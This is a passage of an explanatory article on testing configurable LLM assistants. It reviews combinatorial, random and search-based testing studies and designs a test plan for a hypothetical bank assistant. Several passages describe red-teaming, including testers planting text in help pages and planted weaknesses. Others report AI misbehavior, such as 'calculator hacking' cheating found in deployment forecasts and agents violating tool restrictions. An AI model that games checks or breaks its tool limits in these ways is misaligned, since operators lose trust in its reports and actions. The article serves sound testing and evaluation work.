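Wan and Wang then looked only at questions that a model answered correctly in the original and under all 40 single changes. Qwen2.5-VL had 540 such questions and Qwen3-VL had 658. The two models failed fewer than 0.6% of the joint tests on these questions, but Qwen2.5-VL failed at least one joint test on 28.7% of its questions, and Qwen3-VL on 25.8%. The share was 21% for LLaVA and 61% for BLIP-2, the weakest model, though only 145 of BLIP-2's questions had passed the single changes.

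Each question has 400 joint tests, and the questions that fail tend to fail repeatedly. For Qwen2.5-VL, an affected question failed about seven of these tests on average. An average over all joint tests would still make the Qwen models look almost perfect.

Chance and grading errors explain little of this. The models always picked the most probable token, and when Wan and Wang reran the Qwen models' failed tests, about 90% failed again. Fewer than 1% of the matching tests that had passed failed when rerun. They also reviewed 71 failures by hand and confirmed 57 of them. All 71 came from questions with only one recorded failure, where a single grading mistake would matter most.

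### Twenty-five tests out of 400

Wan and Wang had all 400 results, so they could compare ways of choosing 25 joint tests per question. The table gives the percentage of affected questions for which at least one of the 25 tests failed.

| Choice of the 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 43 | 44 |
| Pairwise covering array, average of 64 arrays | 53 | 57 |
| Pairwise covering array, worst and best of the 64 | 41 to 61 | 47 to 67 |
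| Strongest changes first | 65 | 68 |
| Order learned from the other three models | 80 | 80 |

The arrays beat random choice on average, but the result depended heavily on which array the tester used. For Qwen2.5-VL, the worst array found slightly fewer affected questions than random choice. Starting with the strongest changes beat the best of the 64 arrays on all four models.

The arrays' lead over random choice may also be smaller than it looks. In more than 40% of the joint versions, one of the two changes had no effect, for example because a low error rate left a short question unchanged. The comparison skipped these duplicates and filled the arrays' free places with the strongest changes not yet tried, but it didn't do this for random choice. So perhaps ten of the 25 tests counted for an array came from the strongest-first method.

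For the learned order, Wan and Wang ranked the 400 joint changes by how often each had caused failures in the other three models, on different images. A ranking based on the tested model's own failures did only slightly better, at 81% for both Qwen models. The advantage of the learned order was greatest with few tests. The first ten tests in the order learned from other models found about 70% of the affected questions, compared with about 30% for the strongest changes.

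Building the ranking from scratch took between 327,000 and 420,000 model calls, while testing a new model on 300 questions took 10,000 to 13,000. The ranking is therefore mainly useful to someone who already has full results from earlier models. Even then, a question that passed all 25 tests in the learned order still had a 6% to 7% chance of failing one of the others.

### What "pairwise" guaranteed

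In Wan and Wang's arrays, each joint test has four settings: the kind and strength of the image change, and the kind and strength of the text change. There are five kinds of each change, which makes 25 combinations, so a pairwise array needs at least 25 rows, and 25 are enough. In a 25-row array, blur (an image change) and neighboring keys (a text change) occur together in exactly one row, so only one of their 16 combinations of strengths is tested.

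The failure with "Brown" required a particular blur and a particular text change, each at a particular strength. A pairwise array isn't guaranteed to include that combination of four values. A 4-way array is, but it contains all 400 joint tests.

The same tests can be described by two settings, the altered image and the altered text, with 20 values each. A pairwise array then needs 20 × 20 = 400 rows and finds every affected question. "Pairwise" can therefore mean 25 tests or 400, depending on how the tester divides the system into columns. The bank faces the same choice if it describes each wording of a rule by its tone and strictness. Putting tone and strictness in separate columns shortens the table, but the table no longer guarantees that every wording of one rule is tested with every wording of another.

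It is uncertain how far the percentages apply to the bank's assistant. The four models have only 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, and a single run of each test would have been less reliable with random sampling. Wan and Wang also damaged the inputs but left the instructions unchanged. A tester can guess that heavy blur does more harm than light blur, but a persona, a limit on reply length and a rule about investments have no such obvious order. In the simulated workplace described earlier, adding a third adverse influence even reduced the harm.

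### Six orders instead of 24

Testing the order of answers in a multiple-choice question is a more natural use for a covering array, because all the possible orders are known. Four answers can be arranged in 24 orders, but a sequence covering array needs only six of them to put any three answers in every possible relative order.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applied such an array to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, using questions from eight subjects in MMLU, a standard multiple-choice benchmark. The model answered each question with the answer options in their original order and in six new orders. A question counted as a failure if the model chose a different answer in any of the new orders, whether or not its original answer was correct.

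The failure rate ranged from 21% in marketing to 98% in algebra. The model had answered 88% of the original marketing questions correctly, so it was fairly inconsistent despite a good score. The algebra result is less surprising because the model got only 21% of those questions right, slightly worse than guessing, and guesses rarely agree seven times in a row.

For four subjects, Chandrasekaran and colleagues also ran all 23 other orders. The six orders found 78% of the inconsistent questions in US foreign policy, 88% in computer science, 90% in business ethics and 100% in algebra, with about a quarter of the tests. If a particular order of three answers had caused each failure every time it appeared, the six orders would have found all the failures. The failures they missed must have depended on the order of all four answers or on chance. Chandrasekaran and colleagues noticed that the model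 sometimes gave different answers to the same order, and suggest covering each combination more than once.

The trial didn't include a comparison with six orders drawn at random, which might have done about as well as the array. If a question fails in six of the 23 other orders, a random choice of six has an 88% chance of including at least one failing order. The trial therefore shows that a few orders find most of the inconsistent questions, but not that the array's design was the reason.

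### Synonyms as values

In an earlier study, *Applying Pairwise Combinatorial Testing to Large Language Model Testing* (2023), Garn, Kampel and Leithner used ordinary pairwise arrays to vary the words of a question, treating each word as a setting and its synonyms as the values. They tested two early models, T5 and LLaMA, on yes/no questions from the BoolQ benchmark. They assumed that synonyms preserve a question's meaning, so they could check every new version against the benchmark's answer. They present the experiment as a demonstration that the method can be applied to language models, not as a comparison with other ways of choosing sentences.

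The weak point is the assumption that synonyms preserve a question's meaning. A synonym for "interest" that fits a question about hobbies would change the meaning of one about savings accounts, and the test would then record a failure even if the model answered the changed question correctly. A covering array can make this worse by combining several doubtful synonyms in one sentence. As with paraphrased instructions, someone has to check that the meaning hasn't changed.

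*KomMKonLLM* (2025), a later collection of tests, applies the same idea to six models and 27 questions. It replaces only certain kinds of words and allows at most three synonyms for each. Its consistency score is the share of altered questions that receive the same answer as the original, so a model that gives the same wrong answer to every version of a question gets a perfect score. In *Zusammenfassung*, a German summary of the project, Leithner, Kampel and Garn (2025) list better ways to generate equivalent sentences among their ideas for further work.

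### Groups of four against a guided search

Higher-strength arrays don't necessarily do better than random tests. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, described users' requests by features such as topic, politeness, slang and spelling errors. A language model then wrote a request for each chosen combination. They compared three ways of choosing combinations: at random, by an array meant to cover every group of four values, and by an evolutionary search. The search recombines the features of the requests that have come closest to causing a failure, changes some at random and tries again.

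One study compared a covering array, random choice and a search as ways to choose tests. It tested six models with harmful requests for two hours per run, and two car navigation assistants, one of them a BMW system, for three hours per run. The covering array and random choice performed about equally well. The search's tests had a failure rate 2.2 times that of the best alternative for harmful requests and 2.5 times for navigation.

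One reason may be that an array covers combinations of features, but the model under test receives a sentence. Many requests could be polite, avoid slang and contain two typing errors, and the array includes only the one that the generator happened to write. A run also had time for only about 1,000 tests, which may have been too few to complete a strength-4 array for the navigation assistants' 13 features.

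The search's advantage may be somewhat inflated. GPT-4o-mini scored the replies that guided the search and also decided which replies counted as failures, so the search could benefit from the model's scoring mistakes. In four of the six models, the array and random choice also found more kinds of failure, covering 88% to 92% of the groups of similar failures, compared with 79% to 86% for the search. A tester who wants to know how many different things can go wrong might prefer the array or random choice, even though they are less efficient.

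A follow-up paper, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), covers eight models and more than a million tests. Guided search again found substantially more failures than random or combinatorial testing in nearly all of the 18 set-ups. A version that also rewarded tests for differing from earlier ones found fewer failures than the plain search, but more kinds of failure.

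### Predicting combinations from singles and pairs

Another way to save tests is to run the simple combinations and predict the rest. Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) tried this in *TESTIFAI* on five classifiers. Four classify images, such as traffic signs. The fifth, the language model RoBERTa, decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The changes to its input were synonyms, typing errors, contractions and punctuation.

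Three kinds of change, each absent or at one of five strengths, give 6^3 = 216 combinations. TestifAI runs the 91 with at most two changes, then trains a random forest, a statistical model that averages many decision trees, to predict the accuracy for the other 125. If the changes acted independently, a tester could multiply the accuracies measured under each change alone, but the forest can also learn from pairs whose accuracy doesn't match that product.

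The predictions of average accuracy were off by less than 7% overall, and the method used 60% to 80% fewer model runs than testing everything. For a group made up only of untested combinations of strong changes, the largest error was 11 percentage points. Arif and colleagues also found that starting with singles and pairs gave better predictions than training on the same number of randomly chosen combinations. They warn that the method can go wrong when three changes interact in a way that no pair reveals, and recommend running some triples if a tester suspects this.

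A random forest would be a poor choice for the earlier example of 20 small effects. It predicts by averaging results from its training data, so it can't predict a failure rate above the highest one there. A forest trained on configurations with at most two harmful values would predict a rate of at most 0.09% for the configuration with all 20, which fails 88% of the time. An additive model in log-odds doesn't have this limit.

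### Coverage as a measure of test data

A joint NIST and Virginia Tech project uses combinations mainly to measure how well test data cover the conditions a system will meet. A self-driving car, for instance, has to handle combinations of lighting, rain, fog, pedestrians and road markings. A tester can count how many pairs or triples of these conditions occur in the data and see which are missing, such as pedestrians in fog.

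NIST's project website, *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems CT4AIES*, calls existing coverage metrics "terribly inadequate" for many of the challenges in assuring autonomous systems. It says new measurements will fill this gap and provide safety, security and reliability. The site supports these aims with courses and publications, but doesn't report how many failures better coverage has prevented.

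M3-Test gives a reason to be cautious about the stronger claim. All 64 arrays covered every pair of values, yet the share of Qwen2.5-VL's affected questions they found ranged from 41% to 61%. A tester can use low coverage to identify conditions missing from the data, but can't tell from high coverage how many failures are left.

### The missing trial on instructions

In these experiments, a covering array had at best a modest advantage over uniform sampling for a system with a finite list of settings. Wan and Wang found a modest advantage on average, while in the trials with users' requests the array did no better than random sampling. In both cases, methods that learned from earlier failures did clearly better. This fits the theory, because an array spreads its tests evenly over small combinations of settings, and these models' failures were not spread evenly.

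None of these trials varied an operator's instructions. Liu came close by running all 32 combinations of five agent components, but measured how well the agents answered questions rather than whether they behaved safely. The bank would need a trial that runs a current model under all 1,024 on/off combinations of ten written instructions and records needless refusals and harmful actions.

At 299 conversations per configuration, the total number of conversations would be less than an eighth of the number of responses in M3-Test, although a conversation with tool calls takes far more computation than a short answer about a picture. Researchers could then use the results to check how often the six-test array, the 13-test array and random samples of the same sizes included the worst configurations. If they had the same results for an older model, they could also check whether its failures predict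 where the new model fails. To learn whether an instruction has the same effect when reworded, they would have to repeat part of the experiment with different wording.

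## Building a test plan for a configurable assistant

Without a full trial on written instructions, the bank has to plan its tests before it knows how its instructions combine. It can use a different method for each part of the assistant. Suppose several dozen teams at the bank each configure the assistant for their own products by setting the switches and writing some of their own sentences.

The bank starts by listing what can vary. O'Brien (2025), in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, suggests settings and values for testing military systems that answer questions from documents, such as whether a question contains a typing error or whether two documents contradict each other. Even a simple system has too many combinations to test, and testers can't control every setting. O'Brien advises recording the settings they can't control, so the bank should label each test conversation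 with features such as typing errors or several requests at once.

### Settings that software enforces

A covering array suits the settings that ordinary code enforces. The bank has ten of these, with two values each:

- account lookup, transfers, refunds, help search and stored notes: on or off
- the customer: logged in or not
- a click on the bank's own screen before a transfer: required or not
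- the transfer limit: low or high
- the language: English or Spanish
- the model: one of two pinned versions

An array of strength 3 covers every triple of values in 13 configurations. But when transfers are off, the server rejects every transfer before it checks the limit. If a mistake in that check depends on the limit, the login and the language, the array may include the triple that triggers it only in a configuration with transfers off, where the mistake stays hidden. The bank therefore adds 13 configurations that all have transfers on and cover every triple of values for the other nine settings.

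For each of the 26 configurations, a script sends the bank's servers 60 tool requests in the format used by that configuration's model version. Some requests are valid, while others exceed the limit, carry an expired confirmation, or come from a customer who isn't logged in. An exact rule determines the correct response to each of the 1,560 requests.

Most conditions for combinatorial testing hold here. The list of settings is finite, each value represents only itself, nothing said in a conversation can change the settings, and the same request gets the same response. The bank still has to assume that only a few settings together trigger each failure and that nothing masks it, but the failure records cover programs of this kind. If all 1,560 responses are correct, the bank can then rule out any fault that three or fewer of the settings trigger for these requests.

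The combinatorial tests can't rule out a permitted transfer to the wrong person, because such a transfer passes every check in the code. The columns for language and model version test only whether the servers process requests correctly, not whether either model behaves well in Spanish.

Developers often neglect this layer. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examines branches in agent software that depend on the model's output. Existing tests fully covered 63 of the 165 branches that handle tool actions and exercised neither outcome in another 64. No other category had a higher share of fully covered branches.

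The bank also needs some conversations in which the model itself tries to use the tools. In *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) list every tool that each agent may or may not call, then have a language model write a request to test each entry. In ten systems, the requests led agents to use 54 of 75 permitted tool links and to violate 23 of 248 restrictions. Kahani and Bagherzadeh count a restriction as tested only if the log shows a rejection, a refusal or an attempted call, because a missing call may just mean that nothing prompted the agent to make one. By this standard, the bank has tested "refunds: off" only after someone has asked for a refund and the log shows one of these outcomes.

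### Random draws from real use

For behavior that depends on the model, the bank can draw its tests from its own records. It picks a random customer message from last month, along with the conversation up to that point and the configuration and wording the team was using. The new version of the assistant writes the next reply, and a person judges it.

Let i stand for one combination of configuration, wording and conversation, w_i for its share of real use, and p_i for the probability that the assistant fails in it. A random draw fails with probability

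P = Σ w_i p_i

which is the average failure rate in use. As with the runs of a single configuration, 299 independent clean draws show with 95% confidence that P is below 1%.

This calculation doesn't depend on how the settings interact. A failure counts in proportion to how often it occurs in use, whether it needs one instruction or 20, and even if other instructions mask it in most configurations. The bank does need a judge who catches every failure, and it needs independent draws, which is a reason to take only one per customer. The wordings also come from real use, which matters because results from a single phrasing can be misleading. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that rewriting a harmful query could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

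The result is a rate per reply. If each reply fails 0.5% of the time, independently of the others, a conversation with eight replies has a 3.9% chance of containing a failure. The bank should also multiply the rate by the expected volume to get a number of incidents, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does. With 50,000 replies a month, a rate just under 1% means almost 500 failures a month. That paper also shows that comparisons between models depend on whether incoherent replies count as failures, so the bank has to write down its definition of failure before it starts.

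The average failure rate can be low even when the assistant fails constantly for one small team. Suppose a team accounts for 0.5% of use and its assistant always fails. A random sample of 299 conversations has a 22% chance of including none from that team, and the claim that the average is below 1% would still be true. To bound that team's own rate below 1%, the bank needs 299 conversations from that team with no failures. Last month's records also contain few attackers, and none who have adapted to the new version.

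Mistaken transfers need a stricter limit of 0.1%. To support it, the bank draws another 2,995 cases from conversations in which a customer asked for a transfer. Its records show which transfer the customer finally approved, so a program can flag any difference for people to check.

OpenAI has tried this kind of sampling on a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations from ChatGPT, had a new model write the next reply, and used the results to forecast how often each of 20 kinds of misbehavior would occur after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the researchers predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

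For GPT-5.4, though, the simulation was only about as accurate overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same. It did better in only 11 of the 20 categories, but these included 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its worst forecast was for a kind of cheating called calculator hacking. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, including the tools. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The bank should therefore make its test copies of the account and transfer servers realistic. Usage also changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next, although system prompt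 updates may explain part of this. Their data excluded business customers and companies that use the model through OpenAI's API, so it is uncertain how accurate such forecasts would be for a bank.

A bank that hasn't launched its assistant has no records to draw from. Williams and colleagues also tried a public collection of chats, which gave weaker but still informative forecasts. Chats from a small pilot with real customers would probably resemble later use more closely.

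### Four runs with two explanations

Random draws show how often the assistant fails but are inefficient for finding which instruction is responsible. To find that out, the bank can test a set of configurations in which each instruction is on half the time, then fit a regression that adds the instructions' effects in log-odds.

The choice of configurations matters, as a small example with three instructions shows. These four configurations contain every pair of values.

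| Short replies (E) | Occupation taken on trust (H) | Banking topics only (I) | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | 0.7% |
| off | on | on | 0.7% |
| on | off | on | 0.7% |
| on | on | off | 4.7% |

In log-odds, the results are −5, −5, −5 and −3. One explanation is that E and H together raise the log-odds by 2, while neither has an effect alone and I does nothing. Another is that E and H each add 1 and I subtracts 1. Both fit all four results exactly, because these runs can't separate the effect of I from the interaction between E and H. Statisticians call this aliasing. A regression without interactions would give the second explanation, and the bank might keep I as a safeguard even though it does nothing.

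With all three instructions on, the first explanation predicts a failure rate of 4.7% and the second predicts 1.8%. To distinguish between them, the bank can also run each row with every "on" and "off" setting reversed. In the reversed rows, each instruction's own effect changes sign but the effect of a pair does not, so the bank can use both sets of rows to estimate the two kinds of effect separately.

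For the seven instructions in the bank's original list (C, D, E, F, H, I and J), eight balanced rows and their mirror images make 16 configurations. This design separates the effect of each instruction from the effects of pairs. The effects of the 21 pairs are still aliased in groups of three, so the bank may learn that some pair in a group interacts but not which one.

With 300 conversations per configuration, the experiment takes 4,800 conversations. If about 5% of them end in a needless refusal, the bank has about 240 refusals to analyze and roughly an 80% chance of detecting an instruction that raises the refusal rate from 4.2% to 6.0%. If mistaken transfers occur in 0.1% of conversations, there would be about five, far too few to estimate seven effects. The bank therefore has to measure a more common outcome, such as needless refusals or failures to ask for confirmation, and can't assume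 that an instruction affects rare failures in the same way.

### A regression on prompt components

Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, avoided aliasing by running every combination. They asked models to complete "3+2=" after one of seven short texts or none, and any subset of ten worked examples, five of which were wrong. This made 8 × 2^10 = 8,192 prompts, which they ran on two open models, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B.

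Adding up the separate effects explained 72% of the variation for Mistral and 76% for GPT-OSS. Including interactions among up to four examples raised this to about 85% and 80%. Pairs of wrong examples tended to do less harm than the sum of their separate effects.

The effects of the instructions were hard to guess from their meaning. Telling GPT-OSS to pretend to be a math expert lowered the probability of the right answer about as much as telling it to ignore what came next. Telling Mistral to add by subtracting slightly raised its probability of the right answer. A bank that predicts a sentence's effect from its wording could make similar mistakes.

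Lauziere and colleagues analyzed the probability of a single token, which they could read directly from the open models. They also describe the version the bank needs, which uses log-odds for pass/fail results, but they didn't try it. One-digit addition is also very different from customer service, so the framework is more useful to the bank than the numbers.

### Prompts limited to a few components

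Balanced designs turn on about half of the instructions in each row, which isn't always realistic. If the bank offers its teams a library of 15 optional sentences and lets each team choose three, a row with seven or eight of them would test a prompt that no team can use.

In *TCARD*, Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026) construct designs for this case, with exactly k of the p components in every row. Their algorithm starts from a valid table and swaps components within rows until each component, and each pair of components, appears about equally often. In a trial on math problems, each prompt combined three of 15 instructions. For each design, they ran 21 of the 455 possible prompts on the same 200 problems with Llama-3.1-8B, which took 4,200 model calls. A pilot that tested each instruction alone took another 800 calls.

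Such a design estimates the separate effect of each instruction and assumes that interactions are small. It is not a covering array, because each row contains three pairs and 21 rows can therefore cover at most 63 of the 105 pairs. Every row has exactly three instructions, so adding one always means removing another, and the estimates show only whether an instruction is better or worse than the others in the library.

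Xie and colleagues tuned three designs with the pilot, and all three identified the instructions to set up equations first and to organize the information in a table as harmful. They then tested each design's conclusions on new problems. For eight of nine designs, the three instructions rated worst lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.1 percentage points compared with no instructions. The three rated best raised it by at most 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. The model already solved about 83% of the problems without instructions, which left little room for improvement.

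A random choice of 21 prompts did about as well on the new problems as the tuned designs. Xie and colleagues attribute this to luck, because the random design's estimates were much less precise. That is plausible, but the trial included only one random design, so it is weak evidence that careful construction helps. The more useful result for the bank is that a small experiment can find clearly harmful instructions. Helpful ones will be harder to find if the bank's assistant already rarely fails.

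### A fixed budget for search

The bank then pays people to make the assistant fail. Five testers work independently, each with 300 conversations. They can start from the configurations with the highest predicted failure rates, since the regression covers all 128 combinations of the seven instructions. They may also reword sentences, plant text in help pages and change their approach after every reply.

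Another five testers get the same budget and a copy of the assistant with a planted weakness, such as skipping the confirmation when a customer claims to be in a hurry. If all five find it, the bank can be 95% confident that more than 55% of such testers would, though they might not find other weaknesses as often. If only one of the five finds it, then finding no weaknesses in the real assistant is poor evidence that it has none.

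The bank should report the search results separately from the results of the random draws. Failures that testers worked to produce don't belong in the failure rate for ordinary use, but they still matter when that rate is low.

### Concepts instead of settings

Nobody can list every sentence an operator or customer might write, so some researchers measure coverage in other units. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses directions in a model's internal activations. It feeds the model 100 harmful requests, finds the 64 directions along which the activations vary most, and treats each as a safety concept. A test covers a concept if it moves the activations far enough in that direction.

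One of their six measures, pairwise concept coverage, is the share of the 2,016 concept pairs that are active together in at least one test. It resembles the coverage of a pairwise array, but it counts only the case where both concepts are active, while an array also requires the other three combinations of active and inactive.

A useful measure should rise when a tester adds successful attacks but not when the tester adds harmless requests. On one benchmark with three small models, the average of the six measures rose by 7.7% with successful attacks, 5.8% with ordinary harmful requests and 0.8% with harmless ones. Older measures that count active neurons rose by 21.6% with harmless requests.

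Pairwise coverage was less convincing by itself. In the Vicuna model, it rose by 12.7% with ordinary harmful requests but only 10.4% with successful attacks. In Qwen, it was already at 1.00 before Wei and colleagues added anything, so it couldn't rise in response to the attacks. The method also needs access to the model's activations, which a bank that rents its model doesn't have.

### Sequences of tool calls

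A bank can record tool calls even if it rents the model. With four tools and one to three calls per sequence, there are 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 possible sequences, and the bank can write five customer scenarios for each. It can exclude any sequences that make no sense for a bank and record why.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, present a method called SafeAudit that uses such sequences to look for gaps in existing safety tests:

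1. A language model lists plausible sequences of tool calls, considers how each could go wrong and writes scenarios, such as a transfer to an account number that is out of date.
2. Another step turns the existing tests into short rules that begin with "MUST" or "MUST NOT", each meant to prevent one of the known failures.
3. The researchers add these rules to the agent's system prompt, one after another, and run the new scenarios.
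4. The uncovered rate is the share of scenarios in which the agent still acts unsafely after the last rule.

In a simulated bank, the rate of unsafe interactions uncovered was 6.6% for GPT-5, 10.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.2% for Qwen3-32B, none of which are still the newest models. The rate rose as Chen and colleagues generated more scenarios, then leveled off. They don't claim this plateau means they found every unsafe interaction, because the number of possible ones is unlimited.

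The uncovered rate reflects both what the old tests missed and how well a model follows and generalizes written rules, since the same rules gave very different rates for different models. The judge that labeled the agents' actions was right only 91.5% of the time in an earlier validation, so much of GPT-5's 6.6% rate could come from judging errors. The individual scenarios are more useful to the bank than the percentage, because people can check each one and add the real failures to the bank's tests.

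### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites a study of conventional software by Inozemtseva and Holmes, who found that code coverage was not strongly correlated with a test suite's effectiveness once they controlled for its size. Large suites tend to have high coverage and find many faults, but coverage adds little information beyond what size provides.

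Some newer measures do better than code or neuron coverage. Tambon and Chenouard (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, measure how fully a test suite covers the requirements in a prompt. Tests written using this measure uncovered over 30% more faults than tests written using code coverage. However, Tambon and Chenouard tested programs that a model had written from a prompt, not the behavior of an assistant that runs on a prompt. Wei and colleagues used their measures to select half of a mixed pool of attacks. That half contained 110 to 115 successful attacks on average, compared with 89 when they used neuron coverage. They didn't compare these results with a random selection.

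In the tests with altered images and questions, arrays with full pairwise coverage still missed over 40% of the two Qwen models' affected questions on average. Wan and Wang judge a test suite by the failures it exposes rather than the inputs it covers. The bank can do the same by planting faults in ten copies of the assistant, for example by deleting the confirmation rule or reversing the rule about investments, and counting how many of the broken copies its tests catch. *Who Verifies the Builder?* describes this approach, known as mutation analysis, as a stronger criterion than coverage. The bank can also use the faults its tests miss to decide which tests to add.

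### The budget

The complete plan takes 1,560 scripted requests and 11,514 model runs, plus whatever the bank spends on broken copies.

| Part of the plan | Tests | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Covering arrays for enforced settings | 26 configurations × 60 scripted requests = 1,560 | No fault that up to three of these settings trigger for these requests |
| Random draws from all use | 299 replies | Average failure rate below 1% |
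| Random draws from transfer conversations | 2,995 replies | Rate of mistaken transfers below 0.1% in such conversations |
| Balanced experiment on seven instructions | 16 configurations × 300 conversations = 4,800 | No large effect of a single instruction on common failures |
| Search by ten testers | 10 × 300 conversations = 3,000 | Five testers found no failure, with a measured chance of finding the planted one |
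| Tool sequences | 84 sequences × 5 scenarios = 420 conversations | No failure in the listed scenarios |

The bank should run the experiment, the search and the tool sequences first, because it will want to change the assistant after seeing the results. It should then freeze the prompts and code, run the arrays and make the random draws last, so that the results apply to the assistant customers get.

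If money is short, the experiment is the easiest part to drop, since it mainly helps the bank improve the assistant and choose where to search. Dropping the draws from transfer conversations would save nearly 3,000 runs, but the bank would then have no useful upper limit on how often the failure that costs customers most occurs.

### Wording the claim

A claim based on this plan could read:

> From March 3 to March 14, the bank tested the assistant with the model version, prompts and server code listed in the annex. The servers responded correctly to 1,560 scripted requests in 26 configurations, which together cover every combination of values for any three of the ten settings that software enforces. Reviewers found no failure, as the annex defines it, in 299 replies drawn at random from February's use, one per customer. The bank is 95% confident that the average failure rate in such use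 is below 1% per reply. It found no mistaken transfer in 2,995 further draws from transfer conversations, so it is 95% confident that the rate of mistaken transfers in such conversations is below 0.1%. Five testers with 300 conversations each found two ways, both described in the annex, to make the assistant recommend investments against its instructions. Five other testers all found a planted weakness. The bank makes no claim about the failure rate of any single team's configuration, about instructions written after March 3, or about users who try to make the assistant fail. This statement expires on June 3 or when any alarm listed in the annex goes off, whichever comes first.

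This is longer than a slogan, but each sentence gives a reader something to check. Shorter claims often leave out the number that matters.

| Claim | What the reader should ask |
|---|---|
| "All pairs tested" | Which settings, wordings and model version, and how many runs? One clean conversation in each of six rows is compatible with an average failure rate of up to 39% across those rows. |
| "No failures in 10,000 runs" | How many different conversations? If the bank ran 50 conversations 200 times each, up to 5.8% of similar conversations could still fail every time. |
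| "100% concept coverage" | How many known or planted failures did the tests catch? |
| "Blocks 99.9% of attacks" | Could the attackers adapt, and how many harmless requests does the assistant refuse? |
| "Fewer than 1 error in 100,000" | What counts as an error, who checked, and how many cases? |

The last claim resembles one made by Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarizes hospital patients' records. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. In 2024, the Texas attorney general alleged that its accuracy figures were likely inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The company denied wrongdoing and stood by its figure. HIPAA Journal reports that the settlement included no financial penalty. It required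 clear and conspicuous disclosures about such metrics, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024).

A company needs about 300,000 independent summaries without a severe error to support a severe error rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, and its reviewer must be able to notice such an error. Pieces had announced more than 5.4 million summaries, which was enough material, but the number of summaries produced is not evidence of accuracy unless someone has checked them.
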